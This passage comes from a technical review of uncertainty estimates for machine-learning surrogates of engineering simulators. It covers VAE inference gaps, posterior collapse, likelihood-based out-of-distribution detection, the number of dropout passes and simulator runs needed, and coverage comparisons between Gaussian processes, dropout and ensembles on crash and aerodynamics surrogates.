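The usual encoder returns a separate mean and standard deviation for each latent variable, so its Gaussian cannot represent correlations between them. Suppose $y = z_1 + z_2 + \text{noise}$, with a noise variance of 0.1. Observing $y$ determines the sum of $z_1$ and $z_2$ quite precisely but leaves each value uncertain, and their correlation in the exact posterior is −0.91. The next table compares that posterior with the uncorrelated Gaussian that has the highest ELBO.

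| Quantity | Standard deviation, exact posterior | Standard deviation, best uncorrelated Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ or $z_2$ alone | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| $z_1 + z_2$ | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| $z_1 - z_2$ | 1.41 | 0.43 |

If the exact posterior has two separate peaks, a single Gaussian often covers only one of them. These errors matter directly when the encoder's distribution is the result, as in the bridge study, where the encoder estimated the damage. They affect a surrogate that draws $z$ from the prior indirectly, because its decoder was trained on values of $z$ from a faulty encoder.

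A shared encoder adds a second error, because one network has to produce a good Gaussian for every example. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separate the two. If $q$ is the encoder's distribution for one example and $q^*$ is the best distribution of the same type for that example, then

$$\log p(y) - \mathcal{L}[q] = \underbrace{\log p(y) - \mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortisation gap}}.$$

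In the example above, the approximation gap is 0.88 nats (natural-log units). Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps on images by optimising a separate Gaussian for each of up to 1,000 training examples and estimating $\log p(y)$ with sampling that needs much more computation.

| Training images | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortisation gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
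| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified colours | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortisation gap was the larger one on the two harder data sets. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) separates out a third part, the optimisation gap, which is the loss from not reaching the best encoder the network could represent.

The decoder can adapt to the Gaussian, so a small approximation gap does not show that the Gaussian is harmless. In the MNIST model above, the best uncorrelated Gaussian fell 1.43 nats short of $\log p(y)$, compared with 24.60 nats in a model trained with a more flexible encoder distribution. The first decoder had apparently learned to produce posteriors that such a Gaussian could fit. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) argues that this adaptation limits the decoder, and gives a toy example in which a Gaussian encoder restricts it to a mostly linear function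 of $z$.

A larger encoder can reduce the amortisation gap. Raising the number of units per layer from 200 to 500 cut the gap on Fashion-MNIST from 4.22 to 3.09 nats, but in a related test a larger encoder overfitted and did worse on held-out images. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues for limiting the encoder's capacity.

Another repair is to add a normalising flow, a series of invertible transformations that turn a Gaussian into a more complicated distribution. Cremer and colleagues kept an MNIST decoder fixed and trained new, deliberately weak encoders for it. Adding a flow reduced the approximation gap from 1.91 to 0.43 nats and the amortisation gap from 43.22 to 12.86 nats. Most of the improvement therefore came from the flow's extra parameters making up for a weak encoder, not from its ability to fit complicated posteriors.

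*Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) uses a second network to adjust the encoder for each example. It reports smaller amortisation gaps, with inference still taking only one forward pass. But such repairs have limits. In *Amortized Variational Inference*, Margossian and Blei (2023) prove that a shared encoder can match separate optimisation in simple hierarchical models, but give examples where it can't, including hidden Markov models, in which each latent variable depends on the previous one.

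### Several draws per example

The ordinary ELBO heavily penalises an encoder whose draws often fail to explain the output. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) relaxes this by averaging over $K$ draws before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_K = \mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_K \sim q}\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(y, z_k)}{q(z_k \mid y)}\right].$$

With $K = 1$ this is the ELBO, and a larger $K$ never loosens the bound. If the ratio in the sum is 1 for a fifth of the draws and 0.001 for the rest, the log evidence is −1.61. The bound is −5.53 with one draw, −2.19 with ten and −1.63 with a hundred, so an encoder that is right for only a fifth of its draws can still give a nearly tight bound when $K$ is large.

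Memory use grows in proportion to the number of draws, $K$, as *Hierarchical Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2019) points out. More draws can also make the encoder harder to train. *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* (2018) proves that the gradients' signal-to-noise ratio grows as $\sqrt{K}$ for the decoder but shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$ for the encoder. Going from one draw to 100 would cut the encoder's ratio roughly tenfold.

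*Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders* (Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud, 2017) shows that the importance-weighted objective is equivalent to the ordinary ELBO with a more complex distribution over $z$ than the encoder's Gaussian. A user who trains with $K$ draws but reads error bars straight from the encoder therefore loses some of the benefit. To get closer to the more complex distribution, the user has to draw several values of $z$ and resample them in proportion to their weights.

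### When the decoder ignores z

In posterior collapse, the encoder returns the prior for some or all latent variables whatever the output is, and the decoder ignores those variables. If all the latent variables collapse, different draws of $z$ decode to almost the same output.

The linear model from the previous section, $y = wz + \text{noise}$, shows how this can happen. The outputs have a variance of 5. Suppose the user fixes the noise variance at $\sigma^2$ and training finds the best $w$. The model fits best when its total variance, $w^2 + \sigma^2$, is 5, so $w^2 = 5 - \sigma^2$ when $\sigma^2$ is below 5. When $\sigma^2$ is above 5, the noise alone has more variance than the outputs, so the best $w$ is zero.

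| Fixed noise variance | Learned w (also the spread from z) | Coverage of 95% intervals, spread from z only | Coverage, with decoder noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.18 | 94% | 95% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 92% | 95% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 62% | 95% |
| 6 | 0 | 0% | 97% |

An engineer who decodes each $z$ to a mean and leaves out the noise could get almost any error bar from the same data, depending on the chosen $\sigma^2$.

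*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) analyses the same model with many outputs. The relevant variances are then the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal components. If the eigenvalues are 50, 5 and 0.5 and the user fixes $\sigma^2$ at 1, the model learns the first two components and treats the third as noise. A surrogate for surface pressures could lose small local features this way. Lucas and colleagues note that many public VAE implementations fix $\sigma^2$ at 1.

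Researchers had usually attributed posterior collapse to the divergence term of the ELBO, because it pulls the encoder towards the prior. Lucas and colleagues prove that in the linear model the ELBO adds no local maxima to those of the exact likelihood. In the table above, for example, exact maximum likelihood also gives $w = 0$ when the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 6. Learning $\sigma^2$ together with the weights generally turns the collapsed solutions into saddle points, which training can escape.

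*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar threshold for VAEs in general, with complete collapse occurring when the decoder variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue. The paper's experiments with several architectures agree with this threshold.

Learning the variance helps less in deep networks. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latent variables on MNIST. They counted a variable as collapsed if its divergence from the prior was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the examples.

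| Noise variance at the start | Collapsed, variance kept fixed | Collapsed, variance learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 1 | 27% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23% |

Learning the variance from a starting value of 1 gave the best ELBO, although 48% of the latent variables collapsed. Some of them were probably unnecessary. In a conditional VAE of a deterministic simulator, even complete collapse can be correct, because the samples should have no spread.

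A common remedy, called annealing, raises the weight on the divergence from zero to one during training. Lucas and colleagues found that the posterior typically collapsed again once the weight reached one. Another remedy, "free bits", removes the penalty on a latent variable whose divergence is below a threshold, but Lucas and colleagues cite reports that it makes training less stable. *λ-VAE* (2026) lists further remedies and adds its own, so research on the problem is still active.

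Keeping the weight on the KL term below one throughout training narrows the encoder's distributions, as probably happened in the tests by Ben Azizi and colleagues. With a Gaussian decoder, a weight of 0.001 trains the network as if the noise variance were 1,000 times smaller.

### The decoder's noise

Learning the decoder's variance avoids choosing an error bar by hand, but an unrestricted variance can shrink towards zero. If the decoder's mean equals an observed value exactly, the log density there is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$. This is −0.92 for a standard deviation σ of 1 and 3.69 for a σ of 0.01, and it grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

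A decoder with one shared variance normally can't raise the likelihood without limit by shrinking that variance around one training example, because the other examples would become almost impossible. But a decoder's variance can depend on $z$. Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, prove that the likelihood then has no upper limit, even for a decoder with a single hidden unit.

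Suppose the training outputs are 0, 1 and 2, and the decoder always returns a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 when $z$ is negative and $s$ when $z$ is positive. As $s$ shrinks towards 0, the positive half of the latent space raises the density at 0 without limit, while the negative half keeps the density at 1 and 2 above a fixed minimum.

| s | Log density at 0 | Total log-likelihood of 0, 1 and 2 |
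|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.92 | −5.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | −4.94 |
| 0.01 | 3.00 | −2.72 |
| 0.001 | 5.30 | −0.43 |
| 0.000001 | 12.20 | 6.48 |

The best single Gaussian for these data has a mean of 1, a variance of 0.67 and a log-likelihood of −3.65. By the third row, the absurd model has a higher likelihood, even though half its samples are near-copies of one training example and the other half are centred on that example. Mattei and Frellsen link such solutions to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces too little variety. Weight decay probably helps avoid these solutions.

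A more direct fix is to set a minimum variance $\xi$, for example by adding a constant to the decoder's variance. The log-likelihood of $n$ examples with $d$ outputs each is then at most $-\tfrac{nd}{2}\log(2\pi\xi)$. The minimum also limits how narrow an error bar can be, so the user is again partly choosing its width by hand. Outputs that are only zero or one don't need this fix, because their likelihood is a probability and can't exceed one.

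When the training data come from a deterministic simulator, even a single shared variance can shrink towards zero, because a large decoder may reproduce every training output almost exactly. Estimating the variance from held-out simulator runs would be safer, but it would still give only an average error.

### High likelihood for unfamiliar inputs

A VAE trained on inputs instead of outputs might help identify unreliable predictions. An engineer could train one on the car shapes in the surrogate's training set and distrust the surrogate whenever a new shape has a low probability density under the VAE.

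Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that this can fail completely. Their main tests used Glow, a flow model whose density they could calculate exactly. They report the result in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

| Training set | Test images from the same set | Images from another set |
|---|---|---|
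| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension is about 3,300 bits per image. The model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles assigned far higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. VAEs and PixelCNN, which generates images one pixel at a time, showed the same effect. But Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference to the original effect.

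Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the variance of the data. SVHN's pixel values have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10's but vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Reducing the contrast of images raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood.

A Gaussian example shows why the number of dimensions matters. Suppose the training inputs have independent components with variance 1, and the unfamiliar inputs have the same mean but a variance of 0.8. With $d$ components, the average log density of the unfamiliar inputs is $0.1d$ higher, while the log density of ordinary inputs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$. For 3,072 components the difference is 307, or 7.8 standard deviations. For the 16 shape parameters of the DrivAerML cars it is 1.6, or 0.6 standard deviations. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular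 Anomaly Detection?* (2026) studies why the effect is rare in tabular data, so a surrogate with a few numerical inputs may be less prone to it than one that takes a whole geometry.

A region of high density can still have little total probability if its volume is small. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) notes that the models almost never generate images like the unfamiliar ones to which they assign high likelihood. It argues that simple images occupy a region with few effective dimensions, so the region has little total probability despite its high density. Its detector therefore uses both the likelihood and an estimate of the local dimension, and works much better than likelihood alone.

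The problem remains open. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reviews a series of corrected scores and notes that they all reduce the model's information to one or a few numbers. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) addresses the same failure in flow models.

A better density model may not solve out-of-distribution detection either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) fitted Gaussians to features of photographs, then deliberately made the fit worse by simplifying their covariance. Detection improved steadily as the fit got worse. The paper also shows a diffusion transformer, a much newer generative model, failing badly, and concludes that generative models are not a principled solution.

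### Putting a distribution on the decoder's weights

A Bayesian VAE has a posterior over the decoder's weights as well as over $z$, which adds the epistemic term that an ordinary VAE omits. In the earlier case of a slope learned from ten training examples, an exact posterior for the slope (with a flat prior) would correct the error bar at every input. For a neural network, the posterior has to be approximate.

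In *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019) sample the weights with a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that uses noisy gradients from small batches. After a short initial phase, they save one set of weights per pass through the data. One variant samples many decoders but keeps a single encoder, and the other samples the encoder's weights too.

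They do not use the average likelihood to flag unusual inputs, since it can be as misleading as a single model's. They measure how much the $M$ sampled models disagree about it:

$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_m w_m^2}, \qquad w_m = \frac{p(x \mid \theta_m)}{\sum_j p(x \mid \theta_j)}.$$

If all the models give an input the same likelihood, $D$ equals $M$. If one model's likelihood is much larger than the others', $D$ is close to 1, and the input is probably unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

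| Score | Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST, two classes held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, one encoder | 0.904 | 0.807 | 0.693 |
| Disagreement, many encoders | 0.921 | 0.814 | 0.683 |
| Likelihood | 0.557 | 0.574 | 0.565 |
| Likelihood ratio to a background model | 0.617 | 0.570 | 0.560 |
| Typicality (distance from the usual likelihood) | 0.482 | 0.395 | 0.482 |
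| WAIC (average minus variance over five models) | 0.541 | 0.293 | 0.446 |

The improvement is smallest in the last column, which is probably the closest to an engineer's problem because a new car shape usually resembles the old ones.

*Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?* (Glazunov and Zarras, 2022) tested the idea independently, using three ways of approximating the posterior and each pair of data sets in both directions. Average likelihood failed again, with an AUROC of 0.40 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested against MNIST. With the sampling method that Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato used, the standard deviation of the log-likelihoods across models had an AUROC between 0.925 and 0.999 on all four tests. With SWAG, which needs less computation and fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during training, the AUROC for the same measure fell to 0.20 on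 one of the tests. Detection therefore depends heavily on the quality of the approximate posterior. Both studies measured only how well unfamiliar images were detected, not the coverage of prediction intervals.

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato say that training a VAE with sampled weights doesn't take significantly more computation than training an ordinary VAE, though the sampler may need more iterations to produce varied weights. Glazunov and Zarras found that SWAG added almost no computation, but that the slowest method, which learns a Gaussian for each weight, took up to five times as long to train. They also used 200 sampled models to score each image. Estimating a likelihood takes many draws of $z$, so with 100 draws per model, scoring one image would take 20,000 passes through a decoder.

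## How many simulations, training runs and forward passes does each method need?

Gaussian processes usually need fewer simulator runs than neural networks, but the computation they require grows much faster with the size of the training set. Scheidegger describes this trade-off and notes that networks can train on about a million examples. The length of one simulator run therefore largely determines which method needs less computation overall.

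In the table, $n$ is the number of training examples, $T$ the number of dropout passes, $S$ the number of latent samples and $M$ the number of networks in an ensemble.

| Method | Simulator runs | Training runs | Work per prediction | Memory | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | About 10 per input to start | 1 per output | 1 solve for mean and variance | n² numbers | n³ per training step, n² per error bar |
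| Monte Carlo dropout | 50 to 92,630 in published examples | 1 | T passes | 1 set of weights | n per sweep through the data, none at prediction |
| Variational autoencoder | 500 to 14,000 in published examples | 1 | S decoder passes | Encoder and decoder weights | As for dropout |
| Deep ensemble | 1,000 to 3,252 in published examples | M | M passes | M sets of weights | M times that of one network |

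The ranges for the neural methods are the numbers of simulations the developers had, which may be more or fewer than the problem needed. The variational autoencoder's row is for a single decoder, without sampled weights.

A Gaussian process calculates its variance directly, so its error bar has no sampling noise, while the other methods estimate the spread from a limited number of random outputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* used 20 passes per car for dropout and five for an ensemble. Its Gaussian process needed one pass, but it was an approximation with inducing points, fitted to features a neural network had learned.

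### What a training run includes

Choosing the settings can take longer than the final fit. Gal and Ghahramani searched for the noise precision before training their final dropout networks. On the naval propulsion data, the whole procedure took 276 seconds, of which the final training took 95.

Anderson, Spears and colleagues (2020), in *Meaningful Uncertainties from Deep Neural Network Surrogates of Large-Scale Numerical Simulations*, built a surrogate for simulations of laser fusion experiments. They trained ten networks, with dropout rates from 1% to 10%, and chose the one with a rate of 2%. They also drew 100 samples with different dropout masks at each training step, because their loss included the predicted variance. When they left the variance out of the loss, repeated training runs with the same dropout rate gave very different uncertainties.

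Adding simulations in stages multiplies the training runs. In *Prediction targets and surrogate models for active learning of spinel oxygen carriers*, Juhlin Onbeck, Staničić and colleagues (2026) searched for materials that release a lot of oxygen. They started each search with 1,000 evaluated compositions, added about ten in each of 20 cycles, and refitted the surrogate every cycle. A single model therefore needed 20 fits, and an ensemble of 16 networks needed 320.

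### How many passes are enough?

The number of passes determines how precisely a user can measure dropout's spread. Suppose the outputs are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $s^2$ is their sample variance, calculated with $T-1$ in the denominator. Then $(T-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with mean $T-1$ and variance $2(T-1)$, so the relative error of $s^2$ is $\sqrt{2/(T-1)}$. A small relative error in a variance is half as large in the standard deviation, which gives

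$$\frac{\text{standard error of } s}{\sigma} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(T-1)}}.$$

| Passes | Error of the mean (in standard deviations) | Relative error of the standard deviation | Relative error of the 97.5% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 24% | Too few passes |
| 20 | 0.22 | 16% | Too few passes |
| 50 | 0.14 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 7% | 14% |
| 150 | 0.08 | 6% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 2% | 4% |

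The last column is for users who don't want to assume that the outputs are Gaussian. They rank the outputs and read off the value that 97.5% fall below. The error is given as a fraction of that value's distance from the mean. Estimating the 97.5% point to the same relative precision as the standard deviation takes nearly four times as many passes, and estimating the 99.9% point takes about 18 times as many.

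Published surrogates use widely different numbers of forward passes. Ben Azizi and colleagues used 50, and Juhlin Onbeck and colleagues used 150. Anderson and colleagues used 1,000 because passes through their trained network were fast. Pim and Pryer (2025), in *Surrogate Modelling of Proton Dose with Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Quantification*, predicted the radiation dose from a proton beam. They used 1,000 passes for the shape of the dose curve and 100,000 for the depth the beam reaches, and found that the mean settled after far fewer passes than the variance.

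Going from 50 passes to 1,000 takes 20 times as much computation and cuts the error in the standard deviation from 10% to 2%. Few design decisions depend on whether an error bar is 5.0 or 5.5 drag counts, so 50 to 100 passes are probably enough for most purposes other than tail probabilities.

Outputs that are far from Gaussian need more passes. In the earlier network with two hidden units and a dropout rate of 0.1, each pass has an 81% chance of keeping both units. The chance that ten passes all keep both is 12%, and the error bar would then be exactly zero. With 100 passes, the relative error of the standard deviation is about 12%, compared with 7% for Gaussian outputs.

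Using few samples also lowers coverage, even when the model's predictive distribution is correct. If the true value and the model's outputs come from the same Gaussian distribution, an interval of 1.96 sample standard deviations either side of the sample mean contains the true value 91% of the time with ten samples and 85% with five, the default size of an ensemble. With five samples, the multiplier would have to be 3.04 to give 95% coverage.

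Ranking locations by uncertainty takes fewer forward passes than measuring the width of an interval. For the flow around one airfoil, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* compared maps of dropout's standard deviation from smaller numbers of passes with a map from 40 passes. The rank correlation was 0.86 with 5 passes, 0.94 with 10 and 0.98 with 20.

More forward passes reduce the sampling noise in dropout's standard deviation but not its bias. In the 500-unit network that Verdoja and Kyrki tested, a thousand passes would estimate the standard deviation to within about 2%, but it would still be about 13 times too large.

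Some uses need only one pass, such as Thompson sampling, which draws one prediction per option and picks the highest. Gal and Ghahramani tested this with a simulated agent that made a single dropout pass each time it chose an action. Juhlin Onbeck and colleagues also used Thompson sampling, but they fitted a Gaussian to 150 passes for each candidate and drew a value from it. With 25,000 candidates, each cycle took 3.75 million passes, when one pass per candidate might have been enough.

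### When passes can run in parallel

Dropout passes for the same input are independent, so software can make $T$ copies of the input, give each its own mask and process them together. Gal and Ghahramani write that this takes the same time as one ordinary pass, but it requires enough spare memory and processing capacity. Pim and Pryer cite a related method, BayesDose, in which 100 passes took about nine times as long as one. A single pass of a network that predicts a million surface pressures may fill a graphics processor, so the remaining passes would have to wait or use other processors.

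The number of forward passes can greatly affect the speed-up from a surrogate. Pim and Pryer's simulator took 344 seconds to compute a three-dimensional dose, while their network took 0.027 seconds. If that is the time for one pass, the network is about 13,000 times faster. A thousand passes in sequence would then take 27 seconds, reducing the speed-up to about 13 times.

The amount of computation also depends on which layers use dropout. If only the last few do, the earlier layers give the same result every time and need to run only once per input. If dropout affects only the last hidden layer and the output is a weighted sum of its units, the formula given earlier for that case replaces the repeated passes.

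An ensemble's networks can train and make predictions in parallel, which takes less time but the same total computation. A surrogate that predicts the weather one day at a time can generate many random histories in parallel, but it has to generate the days within each history in order. Simulator runs planned in advance can all run at once, whereas active learning has to wait for results before choosing the next run. Juhlin Onbeck and colleagues compromised by choosing runs in batches.

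### How many simulator runs?

A common rule for Gaussian processes is to start with ten simulator runs per input. Loeppky, Sacks and Welch (2009), in *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment*, studied this rule for 4 to 20 inputs, using functions drawn from Gaussian processes and real simulators. They usually consider a surrogate useful if its root-mean-square error is below 10% of the range of the outputs. For a four-input simulator of a protein in yeast, the error was 2.8% with 40 runs and about half that with 80.

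For the 16 shape parameters of the DrivAerML cars, the rule gives 160 runs, or about 9.8 million core-hours. The accuracy target may be too loose for this use. If the cars' drag spans 100 counts, a 10% error is 10 counts, which is too large for a designer who cares about differences of two counts.

The rule works best when the output changes slowly with the inputs. The table converts results from Loeppky and colleagues for five equally important inputs and a squared-exponential kernel.

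| Length-scale (share of each input's range) | Average error with 50 runs | Increase in runs needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | Below 5% | 1.7 times |
| 0.50 | About 10% | 3 times |
| 0.35 | Above 10% | 5 times |
| 0.25 | Above 10% | About 5,800 times |

The last figure is an extrapolation from experiments with 35 to 100 runs, so it means only that adding runs in that range barely helped. Loeppky and colleagues therefore treat the first set of runs partly as a test. If it gives poor predictions, a moderately larger set probably will too, and the engineer may do better to study a narrower problem.

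For a simulator of Arctic sea ice with 13 inputs, increasing the number of successful runs from 69 to 157 reduced the average error only from 9.9% to 9.6% of the range for the output that was hardest to predict. The largest error for that output fell from 56% to 49%. By contrast, an ocean model with seven inputs needed only 36 runs for fairly good predictions, because at least three inputs had almost no effect on any given output. If an engineer knows in advance that some inputs hardly matter, the rule for choosing the number of runs can count only the important ones.

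Harari, Bingham and colleagues (2018), in *Computer Experiments*, object that the rule relies on strong unstated assumptions. It gives 200 runs for 20 inputs, but even a linear model with every two-way interaction has 210 effects to estimate. They instead calculate a minimum number of runs from the kernel and the required accuracy. For an average error of 5% of the prior standard deviation, the yeast simulator needs at least 21 runs with a squared-exponential kernel. A four-input function needs at least 112 with a Matérn kernel (ν = 5/2) and a length-scale of about 0.7 of each input's range. With the rule's 40 runs, the average error for that function would be at least 13% of the prior standard deviation. The two cases also have different length-scales, so smoothness explains only part of the gap, but an engineer who chooses a Matérn kernel as the safer default should plan for more than ten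 runs per input.

Neural networks have no similarly established rule. Anderson and colleagues had 92,630 simulations for nine inputs, more than 10,000 per input. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* trained its car-crash surrogates on 135 simulations with 33 inputs, about four per input. Each crash simulation gave the movement of 384,862 points at 25 times. These data help a network learn what a typical crash looks like, but they include only 135 examples of how the inputs change the crash.

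Pim and Pryer varied the size of the training set for a simple problem with four inputs. The average predicted depth of the beam stabilized with about 25 training examples, but its variance took about 100. These figures don't guarantee accuracy, because a stable prediction can still be wrong. *Multiscale Assessment of Tritium Behavior in Preliminary Fusion Pilot Plant Design* (2026) compared methods on the same simulations and found that a Gaussian process was more accurate than a neural network. This fits the general view that networks need more data, but one application isn't enough to establish how much more.

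Anderson and colleagues suggest adding simulations until the network's error bars are small enough. In their surrogate, the standard deviation was 1.75 times as large in an input range with fewer simulations as in one with more. This approach relies on the error bars being right, but the spread of dropout predictions can change for reasons unrelated to the amount of data.

### Two hypothetical budgets

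Suppose an engineer wants a prediction and an error bar for each of 100,000 designs with ten inputs and one output. The work runs on one processor that sustains $10^{12}$ operations per second. The Gaussian process takes 100 optimisation steps to train. Each neural network has a million weights and needs about six operations per weight for each training example, and two per weight for a forward pass. Network training goes through the smaller training set 1,000 times and the larger one 100 times. Dropout uses 100 forward passes per design.

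In the first budget, a simulator run takes an hour, and we assume that a Gaussian process needs 100 runs to reach the required accuracy and a network needs 2,000. In the second budget, a run takes one second, and the output is so complicated that every method needs a million runs.

| Time per simulator run | Method | Simulator runs | Simulation time | Training time | Time for 100,000 error bars |
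|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Exact Gaussian process | 100 | 100 hours | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| 1 hour | Dropout | 2,000 | 2,000 hours | 12 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 1 hour | Ensemble of five | 2,000 | 2,000 hours | 1 minute | 1 second |
| 1 second | Exact Gaussian process | 1,000,000 | 278 hours | 9,300 hours | 28 hours |
| 1 second | Dropout | 1,000,000 | 278 hours | 10 minutes | 20 seconds |
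| 1 second | Ensemble of five | 1,000,000 | 278 hours | 50 minutes | 1 second |

When each simulation takes an hour, the Gaussian process saves 1,900 hours of simulation. This saving comes entirely from the assumption that a network needs 20 times as many runs. If both needed 100, the total times would differ by less than a minute. Even with 2,000 runs, the Gaussian process would train in under a second, so computation would be no reason to avoid it.

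With the one-second simulator, the networks need far less computing time than the exact Gaussian process, which would take as long to compute one error bar as the simulator takes to give the true answer. An approximation with 1,000 inducing points would train in a couple of minutes, so this budget rules out exact inference but not Gaussian processes in general.

A conditional variational autoencoder with 100 samples per design would take about as long as dropout to make predictions and up to twice as long to train, but its error bars would omit epistemic uncertainty.

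The ensemble's four extra training runs add less than an hour in either case, so computing time is a weak reason to choose dropout here. It would matter more for a large network that takes days to train. In the second budget, simulating all 100,000 designs directly would take 28 hours, a tenth of the time needed to create the training set. The surrogate therefore saves computation only if it replaces more than a million simulator runs, though it may still be useful if the engineer needs answers in less than a second.

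## Which method has given the more reliable error bars on the same problem?

No method has consistently given the most reliable error bars. Gaussian processes, dropout and ensembles have each come first in at least one comparison and done badly in another. This is partly because researchers measured different things: whether the intervals contained the true values, or whether the error bars were wider for less accurate predictions or for unfamiliar inputs.

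### Coverage on held-out simulations

Two recent studies of car surrogates tested coverage directly and reached different conclusions about dropout. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* used 90 simulations of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier, which differed only in the thickness of two steel parts. It used 85 of them to train a single network with learned dropout rates and, for comparison, an ensemble of ten networks of the same architecture. On the other five, it followed one point on the front of the beam through 101 time steps and counted the steps at which the simulated displacement was within two predicted standard deviations of the mean. The target is about 95% of steps.

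| Test run | Dropout: coverage | Dropout: width of band (mm) | Ensemble: coverage | Ensemble: width of band (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 12.6 | 67% | 11.1 |
| 16 | 100% | 14.5 | 5% | 2.4 |
| 33 | 100% | 14.1 | 67% | 11.1 |
| 37 | 100% | 14.3 | 6% | 3.7 |
| 83 | 100% | 15.3 | 65% | 10.0 |

The ensemble's coverage averaged 42.2%, although its networks were more accurate. Their separate errors averaged 2.89%, compared with 4.50% for the dropout network.

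The cause was an error that the networks had in common. Write the prediction of network $m$ as

$$f_m(x) = f(x) + b(x) + e_m(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the simulator's output, $b(x)$ is the shared error, and $e_m(x)$ is the part that depends on the random start. If the $e_m$ are independent with standard deviation $s$, the spread of the ensemble estimates $s$, whatever $b$ is. The expected squared error of the mean of $M$ networks is

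$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{M}.$$

Training more networks shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. If ten networks have a shared error of 3 mm and a spread of 0.6 mm, the typical error of their mean is 3 mm, so an error bar equal to the spread is five times too small. The spread would match the typical error only if the shared error were about 0.95 times the spread, and nothing in the training ensures this.

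Nine of the ten networks in the bumper test had almost the same error, between 2.45% and 2.50%. They had learned from the same 85 simulations with the same architecture and loss, so it isn't surprising that they made the same mistakes. On runs 16 and 37 they agreed closely, but their errors almost always exceeded the band. The tenth network had trained badly and had an error of 6.69%. On the other three runs, its disagreement with the rest widened the band to 10 or 11 mm, so much of the ensemble's coverage came from this one badly trained network.

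Dropout's perfect score is weak evidence that its error bars are reliable. Successive time steps of one crash are strongly correlated, so the 505 checks provide much less evidence than 505 independent ones would. If we count each run as one test, a method that succeeds on 55% of runs would pass all five about one time in twenty. Coverage of 100% also exceeds the target, so the bands may be wider than necessary. The paper's table lists three of the five test beams with a part thicker than the stated 2.6 mm limit. Either the table contains a mistake or the test mixes interpolation with extrapolation.

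*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* reports a very different result for dropout with a related architecture and learned dropout rates. Its surrogate predicted the movement of a whole car body in a crash, using 135 simulations for training and seven for the final test. At 185 points around the driver and passenger, dropout's nominal 95% intervals contained only 46% of the true displacements. The weight on the entropy term, which pushes dropout rates towards one half, was 0.0001 here and 0.001 in the bumper test. This may explain some of the difference in results, although the weights aren't strictly comparable because the two studies scaled their losses differently.

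The same study also compared dropout, a Gaussian process and an ensemble of five networks on car aerodynamics. It trained all of them on 3,252 fastbacks and tested their predictions of surface pressure and friction on 100 new ones. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time for the Gaussian process, 68% for the ensemble and 51% for dropout.

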